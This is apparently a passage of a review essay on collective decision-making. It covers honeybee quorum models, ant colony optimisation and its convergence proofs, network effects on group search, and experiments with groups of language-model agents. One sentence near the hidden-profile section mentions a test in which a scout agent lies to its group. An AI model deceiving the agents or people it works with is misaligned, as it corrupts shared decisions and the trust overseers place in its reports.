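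| Value of both sites | Critical inhibition | Committed to one site | Committed to the other | Uncommitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.56 | 38% | 38% | 23% |
| 3 | 1.69 | 74% | 15% | 11% |

Pais and colleagues set the quorum at 70 per cent of scouts in several examples. With that quorum, the swarm would move into one of the better sites but keep waiting if it had found only the poorer ones. Pais and colleagues call this *value sensitivity* because the outcome depends on how good the sites are as well as on which is better. Good sites also speed up the choice. With σ still at 3, a small lead grows about twice as fast between two sites of value 5 as between two of value 3.

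When two sites are equally good, chance determines which one the swarm chooses. The swarm's agreement is therefore some evidence that the chosen site is good, but no evidence that it is better than the other.

According to the formula, stronger inhibition makes a swarm willing to settle for poorer sites, though one sentence in the paper's introduction mistakenly states the opposite. For high values of v, the critical level of inhibition is close to 4/v. *Multi-agent decision-making dynamics inspired by honeybees* (2017) uses this inverse relationship as a template for designing groups of artificial agents.

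### Waiting for something better

A deadlock over poor sites is useful if a better site may still turn up. The uncommitted scouts go on searching, and neither group is large enough to trigger a move. In one of Pais and colleagues' simulations, a swarm stayed deadlocked between two poor sites until scouts discovered a third, with a value of 4, which the swarm then chose. Seeley and Buhrman's swarms may have done something similar when they chose a large box that scouts had discovered after several small ones.

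This waiting depends on the swarm having found two poor sites. If it has found only one site of value 2, the equations predict that 88 per cent of scouts will favour it, well above the quorum. In the model, a swarm can therefore choose a lone site that it would not settle on if it had also found another of the same value. Pais and colleagues reply that when two sites are available, real swarms usually discover both before they decide.

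A swarm can't wait indefinitely, because its bees live on the honey they brought and don't forage until they have a home. Pais and colleagues suggest that scouts could gradually send more stop signals. In their simulation with two sites of value 3, σ rose steadily from 0 to 3, and the deadlock broke after σ passed 1.7. This would be a sensible way to lower standards as time runs out, but Pais and colleagues did not test whether bees do it.

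### When one site is better

When the sites differ in quality, strong cross-inhibition can lead a swarm to favour the worse one. At low levels of cross-inhibition (σ), the equations have a single stable outcome, in which the better site has more supporters. Increasing σ at first widens that site's lead and helps it reach the quorum. Beyond a certain level, a second stable outcome appears, in which the worse site is ahead. A swarm can fall into this metastable state if chance favours the worse site early on.

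In one example from Pais and colleagues, a group that favours one site does not switch until the other is better by about 0.5. If the values then change back, the group does not return to the first site until that site is better by about 0.5. When the difference is smaller than this, an observer who knew only the values of the sites could not tell which one the group would favour.

The smallest difference that a swarm can reliably detect also depends on how good the sites are. The gap between the two values has to grow roughly in proportion to their average to rule out the wrong outcome. Human perception follows a similar pattern, called Weber's law, in which people notice a small weight added to a light load but not to a heavy one. Stronger inhibition makes the required gap larger.

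### More than two sites

The two-site result does not carry over to three. Reina, Marshall and colleagues (2017), in *Model of the best-of-N nest-site selection process in honeybees*, showed that with Pais and colleagues' rates, a swarm can't break a deadlock among three equally good sites at any level of inhibition. The reason is visible in the equation for the lead of A over B, which gains a term for C, the share of scouts committed to the third site:

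rate of change of (A − B) = (A − B) × (vU − 1/v − σC).

Supporters of the third site meet more scouts from the larger of the other two groups than from the smaller, so their stop signals narrow the gap between those groups. Raising σ frees more scouts for the leading group to recruit, but it also strengthens this levelling effect. When the three groups are nearly equal, the levelling effect always outweighs the extra recruitment.

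Reina and colleagues solved this by raising the *signalling ratio*, the strength of recruitment and cross-inhibition relative to discovery and abandonment. They also had supporters of better sites send stop signals more often. In their equations, a deadlock between equal sites of value 5 is certain to break once the ratio exceeds about 0.4 with two sites, 4 with three, 24 with five and 60 with seven. The required ratio grows roughly with the square of the number of sites, so a swarm considering many equally good sites may be unable to choose between them.

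A high signalling ratio is risky when one site is better than the rest. If one of three sites has a value of 5 and the others 4.5, a swarm that starts with a ratio below about 2.1 and raises it gradually should settle on the best site. A swarm that starts with a higher ratio may settle on a worse one. If the others have a value of 4.85, no ratio makes the best site the only stable outcome, but choosing a worse site would then make little difference.

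Starting with weak signals and strengthening them only if the group gets stuck therefore seems a good general strategy. Real swarms show some sign of this. Reina and colleagues cite field observations in which recruitment declined over time when the choice was easy and increased when scouts faced five equally good sites.

### Copying where to look, but not what to conclude

List, Elsholtz and Seeley (2008), in *Independence and interdependence in collective decision making*, modelled nest-site choice without stop signals. Their simulated swarms still usually found the best site, which suggests that stop signals matter mainly for reaching agreement and that accuracy comes from something else.

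They gave 200 simulated scouts five sites with qualities of 3, 5, 7, 9 and 10. The probability that an idle scout goes to a site and dances for it is

(1 − λ) × (chance of finding it unaided) + λ × (share of scouts dancing for it).

The weight λ measures how strongly dances direct the scouts' attention. Each scout then dances for a time that depends on her own estimate of the site's quality. A site won if, after 300 time steps, it had more than twice as many dancers as any other and more than a fifth of all scouts were dancing. The table shows how often the best site won in 250 runs.

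| Influence of dances (λ) | Accurate scouts | Inaccurate scouts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 98% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 42% | 38% |
| 0.2 | 4% | 3% |

The accurate scouts typically misjudged quality by a factor of about 1.2, and the inaccurate ones by a factor of about 2.7. This difference in accuracy mattered much less than how closely scouts attended to one another's dances. When dances had little influence, most runs ended without a winner. When List and colleagues removed that influence by setting λ to zero, no clear winner emerged. With λ equal to 1, scouts found only sites that were already being advertised.

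List and colleagues then kept λ at 0.8 but had scouts copy dances without judging the sites. The scouts still agreed quickly, but they could settle on any site that happened to gain early support. In the illustrated run, they chose the second-worst site. The swarm does well when scouts follow one another's dances to find sites but judge the quality of each site independently.

Language-model agents can copy where to look or copy another agent's judgement. An agent that reads about a promising method on a forum and then tests it has copied only where to look. If it posts a favourable summary without testing the method, it adds to the method's apparent support but supplies no new evidence. The number of favourable posts is therefore a poor guide to a method's quality unless readers can tell which agents ran their own tests.

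### How the quorum trades speed against accuracy

A swarm with a low quorum can leave sooner, but it bases its decision on fewer reports. Real swarms usually take several hours to reach their quorum. By then, enough bees have reported on each site for much of the noise in their dances to average out. The decline in dancing also helps accuracy. In an earlier simulation of the bees' behaviour, swarms whose scouts never lost interest decided faster but made more mistakes.

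List and colleagues' results show the same trade-off, although they did not set out to study it. With accurate scouts and λ at 0.5, they compared the strict rule for winning with a looser one that required only more dancers than any other site:

| Outcome after 300 time steps | Looser rule | Strict rule |
|---|---|---|
| Best site wins | 90% | 42% |
| Another site wins | 9% | 0% |
| No winner | 1% | 58% |

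The strict rule eliminated wrong choices, but it left more than half of the swarms without a home. Which rule is better depends on how much waiting harms the swarm and how much worse the second-best site is. Here the best site had a quality of 10 and the second-best had 9, so the looser rule would probably serve a hungry swarm better.

Pais and colleagues varied the quorum, running 500 simulations at each of 50 levels. When one site was sufficiently better than the other, a higher quorum led to fewer errors but slower decisions. The strength of inhibition also affects this balance between speed and accuracy, and for some settings stronger inhibition made decisions faster without making them less accurate.

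How scouts respond to stop signals also affects the speed and accuracy of a swarm's choice. *Non-linear inhibitory responses enhance performance in collective decision-making* (March-Pons, Pastor-Satorras and Miguel, 2025) adds stop signals to a version of List and colleagues' model, with two sites of quality 9 and 10. In one version, each additional opponent increased the effect of inhibition by the same amount, while in another the signals had little effect until about a third of the population was sending them. This threshold made swarms agree faster and more completely, but they chose the better site less often, because whichever group reached the threshold first could suppress the other. March-Pons and colleagues count this as an overall improvement, but their measure of performance divides by the time taken, so it gives speed heavy weight and would be a poor guide where a wrong choice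 would do serious harm.

A higher quorum makes a swarm's decision more reliable when each additional supporter has inspected the site and could have rejected it. But if scouts merely copy one another's dances, a bad site can gather enough supporters to meet almost any quorum.

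## Ant trails and ant colony optimisation

Unlike scout bees, ants that lay trails can influence each other without meeting. An ant walking between its nest and a food source leaves a chemical called a *pheromone* on the ground, and ants that pass later tend to go where the smell is strongest. The French entomologist Pierre-Paul Grassé saw something similar in termites, which drop pellets of earth at random until a few land close together. The small heap prompts other termites to add to it, and it grows into a pillar. Grassé named this *stigmergy*, meaning coordination through the traces that work leaves behind.

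### The double-bridge experiments

In 1990 Jean-Louis Deneubourg and colleagues connected a nest of Argentine ants to a food source by a bridge with two branches of equal length. Dorigo, Di Caro and Gambardella (1999), in *Ant Algorithms for Discrete Optimization*, describe what happened. The ants used both branches at first, but chance soon put a few more ants on one of them. Their pheromone attracted others, and most of the traffic ended up on that branch. If U ants have used the upper branch so far and L the lower, the next ant takes the upper one with probability

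(U + k)ʰ / [(U + k)ʰ + (L + k)ʰ].

Simulations matched the real ants with k at about 20 and h at about 2. The constant k means the first few crossings have little effect, while h makes ants favour a strong trail more than in proportion to its past traffic. After 6 crossings of one branch and 4 of the other, the next ant has a 54 per cent chance of choosing the busier branch. The chance rises to 64 per cent after 60 and 40 crossings, and to 69 per cent after 600 and 400.

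*Self-organized shortcuts in the Argentine ant* (Goss, Aron and Deneubourg, 1989) reports a second experiment, in which one branch was longer than the other. *Inspiration for optimization from social insect behaviour* (Bonabeau, Dorigo and Theraulaz, 2000) shows the results when the long branch was twice the length of the short one. In most of 14 trials with both branches open from the start, the colony chose the short branch. It did so without any ant measuring the branches. Ants that happened to take the short branch both ways got back first, so that branch had more pheromone on it when the next ants had to choose.

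In 18 further trials, the researchers opened the short branch 30 minutes after the long one. The colonies kept using the long branch, as the formula predicts. After 300 crossings of the long branch and none of the short, only about one ant in 250 would try the new route. This species' pheromone evaporates so slowly that the loss over an hour-long experiment is negligible. The colonies therefore settled on the longer route, and the longer they used it, the less likely they were to switch.

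Real ants do not rely on trails alone to find short routes. Beckers, Deneubourg and Goss (1992) found that colonies of another species, *Lasius niger*, systematically chose the shorter of two paths, and that ants turning back partway contributed much more to this than ants marking the path in both directions. In *Path selection and foraging efficiency in Argentine ant transport networks*, Garnier, Guérécheau and colleagues observed that Argentine ants at a fork prefer the branch that bends least from their current direction.

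### The algorithm

Marco Dorigo and colleagues turned trail-laying into a computer algorithm in the early 1990s. They tried it first on the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest tour that visits every city once and returns to the start. Dorigo, Birattari and Stützle (2006), in *Ant Colony Optimization*, set out this original version, called Ant System. Each simulated ant builds a complete tour one city at a time. The program stores a trail strength τ for every pair of cities, and an ant in city i moves to an unvisited city j with a probability proportional to

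τᵢⱼ^α × (1/dᵢⱼ)^β,

where d is the distance between the two cities. The exponents α and β set how much the ants rely on the trail and how much on local attractiveness, which here means that a city is close. Once all the ants have finished, the program updates every trail:

new τᵢⱼ = (1 − ρ) × old τᵢⱼ + the sum of Q/L for every ant that used that link.

The evaporation rate ρ is the share of the old trail that disappears, L is the length of an ant's tour and Q is a constant. Short tours therefore add more trail to their links than long ones. In the bridge experiment, travel time alone produced this advantage, whereas the algorithm calculates it from L.

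In a small example, four cities lie at the corners of a rectangle with sides of 3 and 4 and diagonals of 5. There are three possible tours. The tour around the edge has a length of 14, the one using the diagonals and the short sides has a length of 16, and the one using the diagonals and the long sides has a length of 18. α and β are 1, ρ is 0.5, Q is 10 and every trail starts with a strength of 1.

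1. **Build tours.** An ant's first move depends only on distance, because the trails are equal. The weights are 1/3, 1/4 and 1/5, so it takes the short side with a probability of 43 per cent, the long side with 32 per cent and the diagonal with 26 per cent. Suppose it takes the short side. Two cities remain, at distances of 4 and 5, and it chooses the nearer with a probability of 56 per cent. The last city is then forced. Over all such paths, an ant has a 44 per cent chance of building the shortest tour.
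2. **Evaporate.** Suppose four ants build tours of 14, 14, 16 and 18. Every trail falls from 1 to 0.5.
3. **Deposit.** Each ant adds 10 divided by the length of its tour to every link it used: 0.71 for a tour of 14, 0.63 for 16 and 0.56 for 18.

| Link | After evaporation | Deposits | New trail | Chance of being an ant's first move, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each short side | 0.5 | 2.05 | 2.55 | 43% → 47% |
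| Each long side | 0.5 | 1.98 | 2.48 | 32% → 34% |
| Each diagonal | 0.5 | 1.18 | 1.68 | 26% → 19% |

In the next iteration, an ant has a 55 per cent chance of building the shortest tour. Ants become less likely to choose the diagonals because only the two longer tours use them.

With four cities, a program could simply list every tour. Ant System's early tests went up to 75 cities, which have more than 10¹⁰⁷ possible tours but only 2,775 links to mark. Because ants mark links rather than whole tours, an ant can combine good stretches from different earlier tours into a tour that no ant has built before. The agents in the sample-and-adopt model can't do this because they choose from a fixed list.

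The method depends on good solutions having parts in common. Bonabeau and colleagues report that ant algorithms do worse than other methods on problems generated uniformly at random, where many links are equally likely to belong to a good solution. The original Ant System was also not competitive with the best specialised methods for the travelling salesman problem. Dorigo and Stützle write in a later overview, also called *Ant Colony Optimization*, that the strongest versions usually add a *local search*. This improves each ant's tour by small changes, such as swapping two links, before the program updates the trails.

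### Evaporation and limits on trail strength

An ant algorithm can commit to a route too early, as the colonies on the bridge did. In the four-city example, all four ants build the longest tour in the first iteration in about one run in 360. An ant's chance of building that tour again then rises from 23 to 69 per cent, and its chance of building the shortest falls from 44 to 18 per cent.

Evaporation is the usual remedy, and Bonabeau and colleagues say that computer scientists had to make it faster than is biologically plausible. It makes new deposits count for more relative to old ones. Halving every trail doesn't by itself change the ants' choices, because the choice rule depends only on the ratios between trails. The greater weight on new deposits helps a colony abandon an old route once some ants have found a better one, but it also makes the colony react more strongly to a few unlucky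 tours. If no ant uses a link, evaporation keeps weakening it relative to the links in use.

If the ants in the example stayed on the longest tour for ten iterations, the trail on the short sides would fall to about 0.001, and an ant's chance of building the shortest tour would be about 0.03 per cent. If the program kept every trail at 0.1 or above, the chance would be about 3 per cent, so at least one of the four ants would find the shortest tour in roughly one iteration in nine. A lower limit therefore has much the same effect as the exploration rate μ in the sample-and-adopt model. The constant k in the formula for real ants also has this effect. It doesn't evaporate, so the ants return to choosing evenly as a trail fades.

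MAX–MIN Ant System, one of the most successful versions, sets a lower and an upper limit on trail strength. All trails start at the upper limit, which keeps early differences between them small. Only the best ant may deposit, and the trails are reset from time to time. In another version, Ant Colony System, each ant removes a little of the trail from every link it crosses, which makes later ants more likely to choose other links.

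Weak trails are also useful when the problem changes during the search. In AntNet, an algorithm for routing data through a network, software agents travel the network and reinforce the routes on which they met little congestion. In a simulation shown by Bonabeau and colleagues, traffic surged for two minutes, and AntNet delivered as much data as the best competing methods, with much shorter delays. Old trails can still hinder the search. According to Scientific American, a virtual ant that finds a well-used path blocked has to turn round, and is then likely to go back the way it came, because that path usually has the strongest trail nearby.

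### What the convergence proofs guarantee

Walter Gutjahr gave the first proofs that an ant algorithm, called Graph-based Ant System, finds the best solution. Manthey, van Rhijn and colleagues (2025) summarise and extend his results in *Convergence and Running Time of Time-dependent Ant Colony Algorithms*. With a constant evaporation rate and no lower limit on trail strength, the algorithm finds an optimal solution with probability 1 − ε. The value of ε depends on the number of ants, the size of the solution and the evaporation rate, but not on how long the algorithm runs. If the ants miss the best route early on, its trail may fade so quickly that they never find it, even in unlimited time.

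Gutjahr later found two ways to raise the probability to 1:

- **Slowing evaporation.** The evaporation rate falls as the run goes on. Manthey and colleagues prove that a rate of α/k in round k is slow enough, where α is less than 1/(2L) and L is the greatest number of points that the best route could contain. (This α is not the exponent in the choice rule.) The trail on an unused route then fades so gradually that the ants' chances of finding it, added up over all future rounds, have no limit.
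- **A falling lower limit.** The evaporation rate stays constant, but no trail may drop below a minimum that itself shrinks very slowly, in proportion to 1/log(m + 1) in round m.

In both cases, the trails eventually disappear everywhere except on one optimal solution.

Thomas Stützle and Dorigo proved a different result, which covers versions used in practice, including MAX–MIN Ant System. Their proof requires a lower limit on pheromone that stays above zero. *Ant Colony Optimization Theory*, a set of university notes on their work, distinguishes convergence in value, where the ants are certain to find an optimal solution eventually, from convergence in solution, where they eventually build it every time. A fixed lower limit guarantees only the first, because it also keeps the ants trying other routes for ever.

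Neither kind of guarantee is much use in practice. As Manthey and colleagues note, ants that ignored the trails and walked at random would also be certain to find the best route eventually. Suppose a lower limit ensures that every available city has at least a 1 per cent chance of being an ant's next move. A tour of 50 cities involves 48 real choices, so the guaranteed chance of building the best tour is about 1 in 10⁹⁶ per attempt. The trails should make the real chance far higher, but the proof doesn't rely on that. Manthey and colleagues' own time limit for slowing evaporation is similarly weak, because it contains the factor n²ᴸ, where n is the number of points in the network. This factor is 10²⁰ if n and L are both 10.

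Results about speed exist mainly for easy problems, such as finding the shortest route from every point in a network to a single destination, which standard methods solve quickly. An earlier analysis had found that MAX–MIN Ant System takes exponentially long on some networks if all the ants start from the same point, and that placing an ant on every point solves this. Manthey and colleagues added to that improved algorithm Gutjahr's two remedies, each of which makes success certain in the long run for a different ant algorithm. The expected number of rounds grows no faster than about n⁴ ln n with a falling lower limit, but with slowing evaporation it grows exponentially with the square root of n on some networks.

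### How far a shared forum resembles a trail

A forum or code repository shared by language-model agents works like an ant trail in some ways. A post records an approach that an agent has tried, and it remains after the agent moves on. Replies and follow-up work make the post more prominent, which attracts more agents. Nobody needs to list the options beforehand, and an agent can combine parts of several earlier solutions. The same was true of the message board that OpenAI's agents improvised in July 2026.

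Posts on most forums don't fade as pheromone does, so a post from the first hour is just as legible on the last day. If the software ranks posts by total replies, an early favourite can keep its lead as the long branch did. Developers can add forgetting, for instance by ranking posts only on recent replies. Tan and colleagues did something close to resetting the trails in MAX–MIN Ant System when they wiped their team's memory and restarted it from its best solution.

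A forum only partly resembles an ant trail. Dorigo and colleagues (2006) define stigmergy as indirect, local and non-symbolic communication. A forum is indirect, but agents can usually read it from anywhere, and its posts contain reasons. An ant can't learn from a trail why earlier ants went that way, but a language-model agent can read the argument for a method, run the code and post a counterexample. A single convincing correction could end a line of work that had attracted dozens of replies, whereas a colony on the bridge had no such way to cancel a trail.

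An ant has to cross a branch to leave pheromone there, and in Ant System the program calculates every deposit from the length of a finished tour. Agents on a forum may praise something they haven't tested. They are able to check, so whether a forum corrects mistakes better than a trail depends on how often they do.

Forgetting also does more harm in a forum than in an ant colony, because a post can record that a method failed and why, while later ants can't tell from a faded trail whether the route was bad or merely unused. Such a record may save other agents from repeating the attempt, so a developer who makes old posts fade may want to exempt reports of failure.

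## How networks and diversity affect the search

How much agents see of one another's work affects how fast a good option spreads and how soon the whole group is working on the same one. An ant can follow only the trails it walks across, while an agent on a shared forum may be able to read every post. Researchers study these effects with *networks*, in which each agent sees only the choices and results of its neighbours. A network is *efficient* if news reaches everyone in few steps. The usual measure is the average path length, the number of steps between two agents averaged over all pairs.

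### Why a slower network might win

Lazer and Friedman (2007) argued in *The network structure of exploration and exploitation*, based on a simulation, that efficient networks do worse on hard problems in the long run. A hard problem here is a *rugged landscape*, a set of solutions with many peaks. Each peak is better than every solution close to it, but most peaks are worse than the best one. Suppose a solution is a string of three digits, each 0 or 1. The string 111 scores 100, 000 scores 70 and all the others score 50. Changing any one digit of 000 lowers the score by 20, so an agent there will never reach 111 by improving one digit at a time.

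Copying can rescue such an agent, but it also spreads mediocre solutions. If everyone copies the best solution in view, a fully connected group of 100 can end up on a single peak after one round. If the agents instead form a ring and each sees two agents on each side, a solution needs 25 rounds to reach the farthest agent. Meanwhile, agents it hasn't reached keep climbing other peaks, one of which may be higher. Lazer and Friedman found that a group whose members saw only their immediate neighbours reached better solutions in the long run than a fully connected group.

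### People did better in efficient networks

Mason and Watts (2012), in *Collaborative learning in networks*, tested the idea on people and found the opposite. In 256 online experiments, groups of 16 searched for a hidden peak. The main task was a game about drilling for oil on a desert map, in which players had 15 rounds and could see where three neighbours had drilled and what they had earned. The eight networks all gave each player three neighbours, but their average path lengths ranged from 2.20 to 3.87. Groups with shorter paths earned more, even though Mason and Watts had designed the maps to favour slow networks.

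Their explanation is that people copy imperfectly. The simulated agents moved straight to the best solution they could see. The players copied only sometimes, and inexactly, so their groups kept enough variety to keep searching while good solutions spread.

The result comes from only eight networks. *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (He, Kuhlman and Deng) re-analysed 232 of the human games. Longer paths were associated with lower payoffs, and the association was statistically significant when each game counted as one observation (p = 0.010) but not when each network did (p = 0.082).

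Barkoczi and Galesic (2016), in *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance*, used a simulation to show that whether sparse or efficient networks perform better can depend on how agents copy. In each round, an agent looked at three others and considered either the best of their solutions or the most common one. It switched if that solution was better than its own. If not, it tried changing one digit of its own solution and kept any improvement. Over 200 rounds on a rugged landscape, sparse networks performed better when agents considered the best solution, and efficient networks performed better when agents considered the most common one.

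The most common of three solutions is often no better than the agent's current one, and the agent then spends the round searching independently. This slows copying, so the group can do well on a fast network. In every network, agents that looked for the most common solution also got better long-run results than agents that looked for the best one. Mason and Watts's players may have behaved similarly, since they were disproportionately likely to copy a solution that two or three neighbours shared.

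Groups of people do not always do better with efficient networks, however. *Impact of network structure on collective learning* (Brackbill and Centola, 2020) describes data science competitions in which groups with inefficient networks did significantly better in every trial. An organiser who knows only the network therefore can't tell whether adding connections will help.

### Sharing solutions or sharing ideas

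Agents can also share their skills rather than finished solutions. In *Copy or collaborate?*, Akçakır, Lang and Lamberson (2025) gave each of 16 simulated agents one of 100 skills, which let it see a few promising spots beyond its immediate surroundings. An agent could either copy its best neighbour or "collaborate" by asking what its neighbours' skills would reveal from its own position.

With the paper's settings, an agent sees on average about one extra spot when alone, about three when it asks two neighbours in a line, and about 15 when it asks all 15 others in a fully connected group. Dense networks therefore outperformed sparse ones when agents mostly collaborated, but did worse when agents mostly copied. On rugged landscapes, the best solution found by groups that only copied was worse than the best found by agents working alone.

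Copying did raise the average member's payoff, but whether that matters depends on the task. An engineering team needs only one member to find a good design, while a colony of foraging bees gains little if one bee finds a rich patch and the rest return with nothing. *How intermittent breaks in interaction improve collective intelligence* (Bernstein, Shore and Lazer, 2018) describes the same trade-off in people, whose influence on one another raises the average quality of their solutions but lowers the quality of the best one.

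Timing can ease the trade-off. Bernstein and colleagues found that groups in intermittent contact could do better than groups in constant contact, because the breaks gave members time to search independently. In Akçakır and colleagues' simulation, fully connected groups that collaborated first and copied later achieved both a high best payoff and a high average payoff. Hemmatian and colleagues cite experiments in which networks that grew denser over time could outperform any fixed network, for much the same reason.

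### Sixteen language-model agents on the same networks

In July 2026, He and colleagues put groups of 16 language-model agents on Mason and Watts's eight networks. Every agent used the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. The groups searched 60 new maps with payoffs from 0 to 100 and three levels of difficulty. The researchers also ran groups that used statistical search methods and groups that guessed at random, for a total of 2,400 games across five types of agent.

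In 7,677 of 7,680 cases, an agent made its first guess at the exact centre of the map. The centre is a reasonable place for one agent to start, but 16 agents that all start there learn no more from their first guesses than one would. On the hardest maps, only about 5 per cent of locations score 80 or more, but 16 random guesses would include at least one of these 56 per cent of the time.

He and colleagues then added one sentence telling agents to pick their first guess uniformly at random. This raised the average payoff over the whole game by 9.44 points and the payoff in the last round by 6.53. The difference between the best and worst networks was less than 3 points for every type of artificial agent. With random first guesses, each extra step of average path length lowered a group's payoff by 1.37 points, but path length had no significant effect on groups that started at the centre.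 Shorter paths helped as much on hard maps as on easy ones, so the results again did not support Lazer and Friedman's prediction.

Two of the other agent types used *Bayesian optimisation*. This method fits a smooth surface through all the payoffs an agent has seen, including its neighbours', and estimates how uncertain the surface is at each point. One version, called *upper confidence bound*, then chooses the point with the highest value of

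predicted payoff + κ × uncertainty,

where κ sets how much the agent explores. If κ is 2, a point with a predicted payoff of 70 and an uncertainty of 10 scores 90. It beats a safer point with a prediction of 80 and an uncertainty of 2, which scores 84. The other version chooses the point with the largest expected improvement on the best payoff so far.

In the table, a group "finds the peak" if any member earns at least 99, and a guess counts as copying if it is within three squares of a neighbour's previous guess. Ranges cover the three levels of difficulty and, for Bayesian optimisation, both versions.

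| Type of agent | Payoff in last round | Games in which the group found the peak | Copying rate | Correlation between copying and payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, usual prompt | 84–91 | 25–54% | 77% | 0.25 |
| Language model, random first guess | 93–97 | 62–76% | 86% | 0.42 |
| Bayesian optimisation | 97–100 | 91–99% | 74–75% | 0.87–0.90 |
| Random guessing | 39–47 | 11% | under 1% | – |
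| People (on different maps) | – | – | 54% | 0.69 |

Bayesian optimisation suits this task unusually well because nearby points on the maps have similar payoffs, so its lead might not carry over to writing software. Still, the language-model agents saw the same evidence and used it less well. The weak correlations in the last column are He and colleagues' evidence that these agents copied with little regard for payoff.

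However, the measure of copying also counts agents that have found the peak and stay there together, which probably explains part of the high correlation for Bayesian optimisation. There is clearer evidence that guesses became less varied. By the last round, the average distance between two agents' guesses had fallen to 2 or 3 squares in every group that learned, compared with 10 in groups of people. Once all the agents are in the same place, it no longer matters who can see whom, and the network had no detectable effect on payoffs in the last round.

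These results all come from one model and one prompt template. Other models may not start at the centre, but any tendency that copies of a model share could waste their first guesses in the same way.

### Choosing whom to ask

Mason and Watts's players could not choose their neighbours, but language-model agents often decide for themselves whom to consult. *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (Choi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how well they do this. An agent had to pass arithmetic questions to one of two peers for 50 rounds. One peer answered correctly 60 per cent of the time and the other 50 per cent. The agent did not know these rates, but it saw each peer's record so far.

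Agents using Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5 tended to commit to one peer within the first few rounds. Over 30 runs, most chose the better peer either nearly every time or hardly ever. An upper confidence bound algorithm kept checking the less-tested peer and more reliably came to favour the better one.

A few rounds are too few to tell these peers apart. After three questions each, the worse peer is ahead in about 25 per cent of cases and level in another 30 per cent. Even after 25 questions each, it is ahead about one time in five. The agents' mistake was to stop collecting evidence, since no method could reliably identify the better peer in 50 rounds. An agent that stays with the worse peer has a regret of only 0.1 here, but the regret would be larger if the peers differed more or the agent worked for longer.

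Telling the agents to balance exploring against using what they knew did not solve the problem. In further tests with seven models, agents given such a prompt often did worse than agents that chose a peer at random. Choi and colleagues got better results by having a program, rather than the language model, choose the peer. The program estimates how useful each peer will be, adds a bonus for uncertainty and picks the peer with the highest total. If usefulness is a linear function of the measured features of an interaction, the program's expected regret per round falls towards zero over time. They also construct a case in which regret never disappears if the agent always chooses the peer with the best record.

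A one-sentence instruction worked for He and colleagues but not here, perhaps because making a random first guess is a single action. Balancing exploration against past results requires a new judgement in every round.

### Copies of one model think alike

Agents can lose variety without seeing one another's work. Of 30 Anthropic agents, 18 named their branch of the code "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". In another test, agents were free to make anything impressive, and more than half built either a ray tracer, which draws realistic images, or a compiler that can compile itself. Although these agents could talk to one another, those with similar projects ran into similar failures.

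A standard formula shows how much similarity can cost. If the errors of n agents have a correlation of r with one another, averaging their estimates is only as accurate as averaging

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent estimates. With a correlation of 0.3, 30 agents are worth about three independent ones. Increasing the group to 300 hardly helps, because the total can never exceed 1/r, or 3.3. Anthropic did not measure this correlation, and the chance of choosing the same file name may say little about the chance of making the same mistake in a proof.

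Agents that behave alike can also overload the resources they share. In an Anthropic test with a limited job queue and no other way to coordinate, agents wrote programs that checked the queue up to 30 times a second. One run produced 2.4 million job requests, of which the system accepted 117. Frequent requests might have worked for one agent, but they failed when all the agents sent them.

Developers can restore some variety by giving copies different starting points, as Anthropic did with the vague suggestions for its nine automated researchers. They can also mix models. Hemmatian and colleagues review evidence that groups whose members approach a problem differently can outperform groups of stronger but more similar members. The benefit is limited because members that differ too much work together less easily.

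### Facts that only one member holds

Diversity is useful only if agents share what makes them different. Anthropic tested this with a *hidden profile*, a task psychologists have long used with people, in which the facts that everyone knows point to the wrong choice. Suppose four agents all know the same three arguments for option A, and each also knows a different argument for option B. Each agent prefers A because it knows three arguments for A and only one for B. Together they know four arguments for B and three for A, but this helps only if they mention the arguments that no other agent knows.

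In Anthropic's experiment, groups of four agents discussed decisions such as whom to hire or which property to buy, then voted. Groups using Claude Mythos 5 chose the better option about 85 per cent of the time. Groups using the other models did so 17 to 36 per cent of the time, which is worse than tossing a coin. A single agent that had all the facts was nearly always right, so the groups failed because they didn't pool the facts, not because they misjudged them. Each model played 400 episodes, so a gap this large is unlikely to be luck.

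More connections would not have fixed this, since the members could already talk to one another. Groups of people fail in a similar way. They discuss what everyone already knows, and members with unusual facts either don't mention them or give way once the others agree. Telling agents to trust a lone dissenter would be risky, as Anthropic's test with a lying scout shows.

### What the hunt for software flaws supports

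In Anthropic's hunt for software flaws, the 45 agents that shared a forum also reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided which were valid and new. Both they and the independent agents used Claude Mythos Preview, but the two searches differed in more than the forum:

| | Group with a forum | Independent agents |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws found | 266 | 21 |
| Tokens used | 27 million | 6.5 million |
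| Flaws per million tokens | 9.9 | 3.2 |
| Where agents looked | Anywhere in the 15 projects | Assigned sections of the core code |

Half of the group's flaws were in the core code. Counting only those lowers its rate to roughly five per million tokens, but the comparison is still uneven because the group's 27 million tokens include its work outside the core.

The experiment therefore supports letting a group of agents decide where to look, at least when a problem divides into many separate parts. It doesn't show how much the forum contributed, because there was no third set of 45 agents with the same freedom and number of tokens but no way to communicate. The forum may well have helped, since the agents built tools and came to specialise in particular kinds of flaw. The choice of model also mattered a great deal, as a group using Claude Opus 4.8 found only 41 flaws.

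The overlap of 12 flaws also allows a rough estimate of how many remain. If every flaw were equally easy to find, the core code would contain about 230, of which the two searches together found about 140. The true total is probably above 230, because easy flaws are more likely to turn up in both searches.

### Which tasks gain from more agents

Kim and colleagues compare teams across the widest range of task types. The table shows how the best and worst of their four kinds of team performed relative to a single agent on five of the six benchmarks.

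| Task | Best kind of team | Worst kind of team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +81% | +57% |
| Web browsing | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | +6% | −11% |
| Fixing software | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in Minecraft | −39% | −70% |

The Minecraft tasks show how a team can hinder its own work. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A team with a coordinator assigned separate agents to research the recipe, check the inventory and do the crafting. The recipe was quick to find and every agent could already see the inventory, so the first two agents added only messages.

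Teams whose members worked separately did worst on web browsing. This is weak evidence against independent search, because the program that combined their answers joined them together without comparing them or taking a vote. A group that picked the best answer might have done much better.

Kim and colleagues also found that teams tended to do worse than a single agent once that agent could solve more than about 45 per cent of the tasks. If this pattern holds, the tasks on which teams help will change as models improve. They tested models up to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and newer models can do many more tasks alone.

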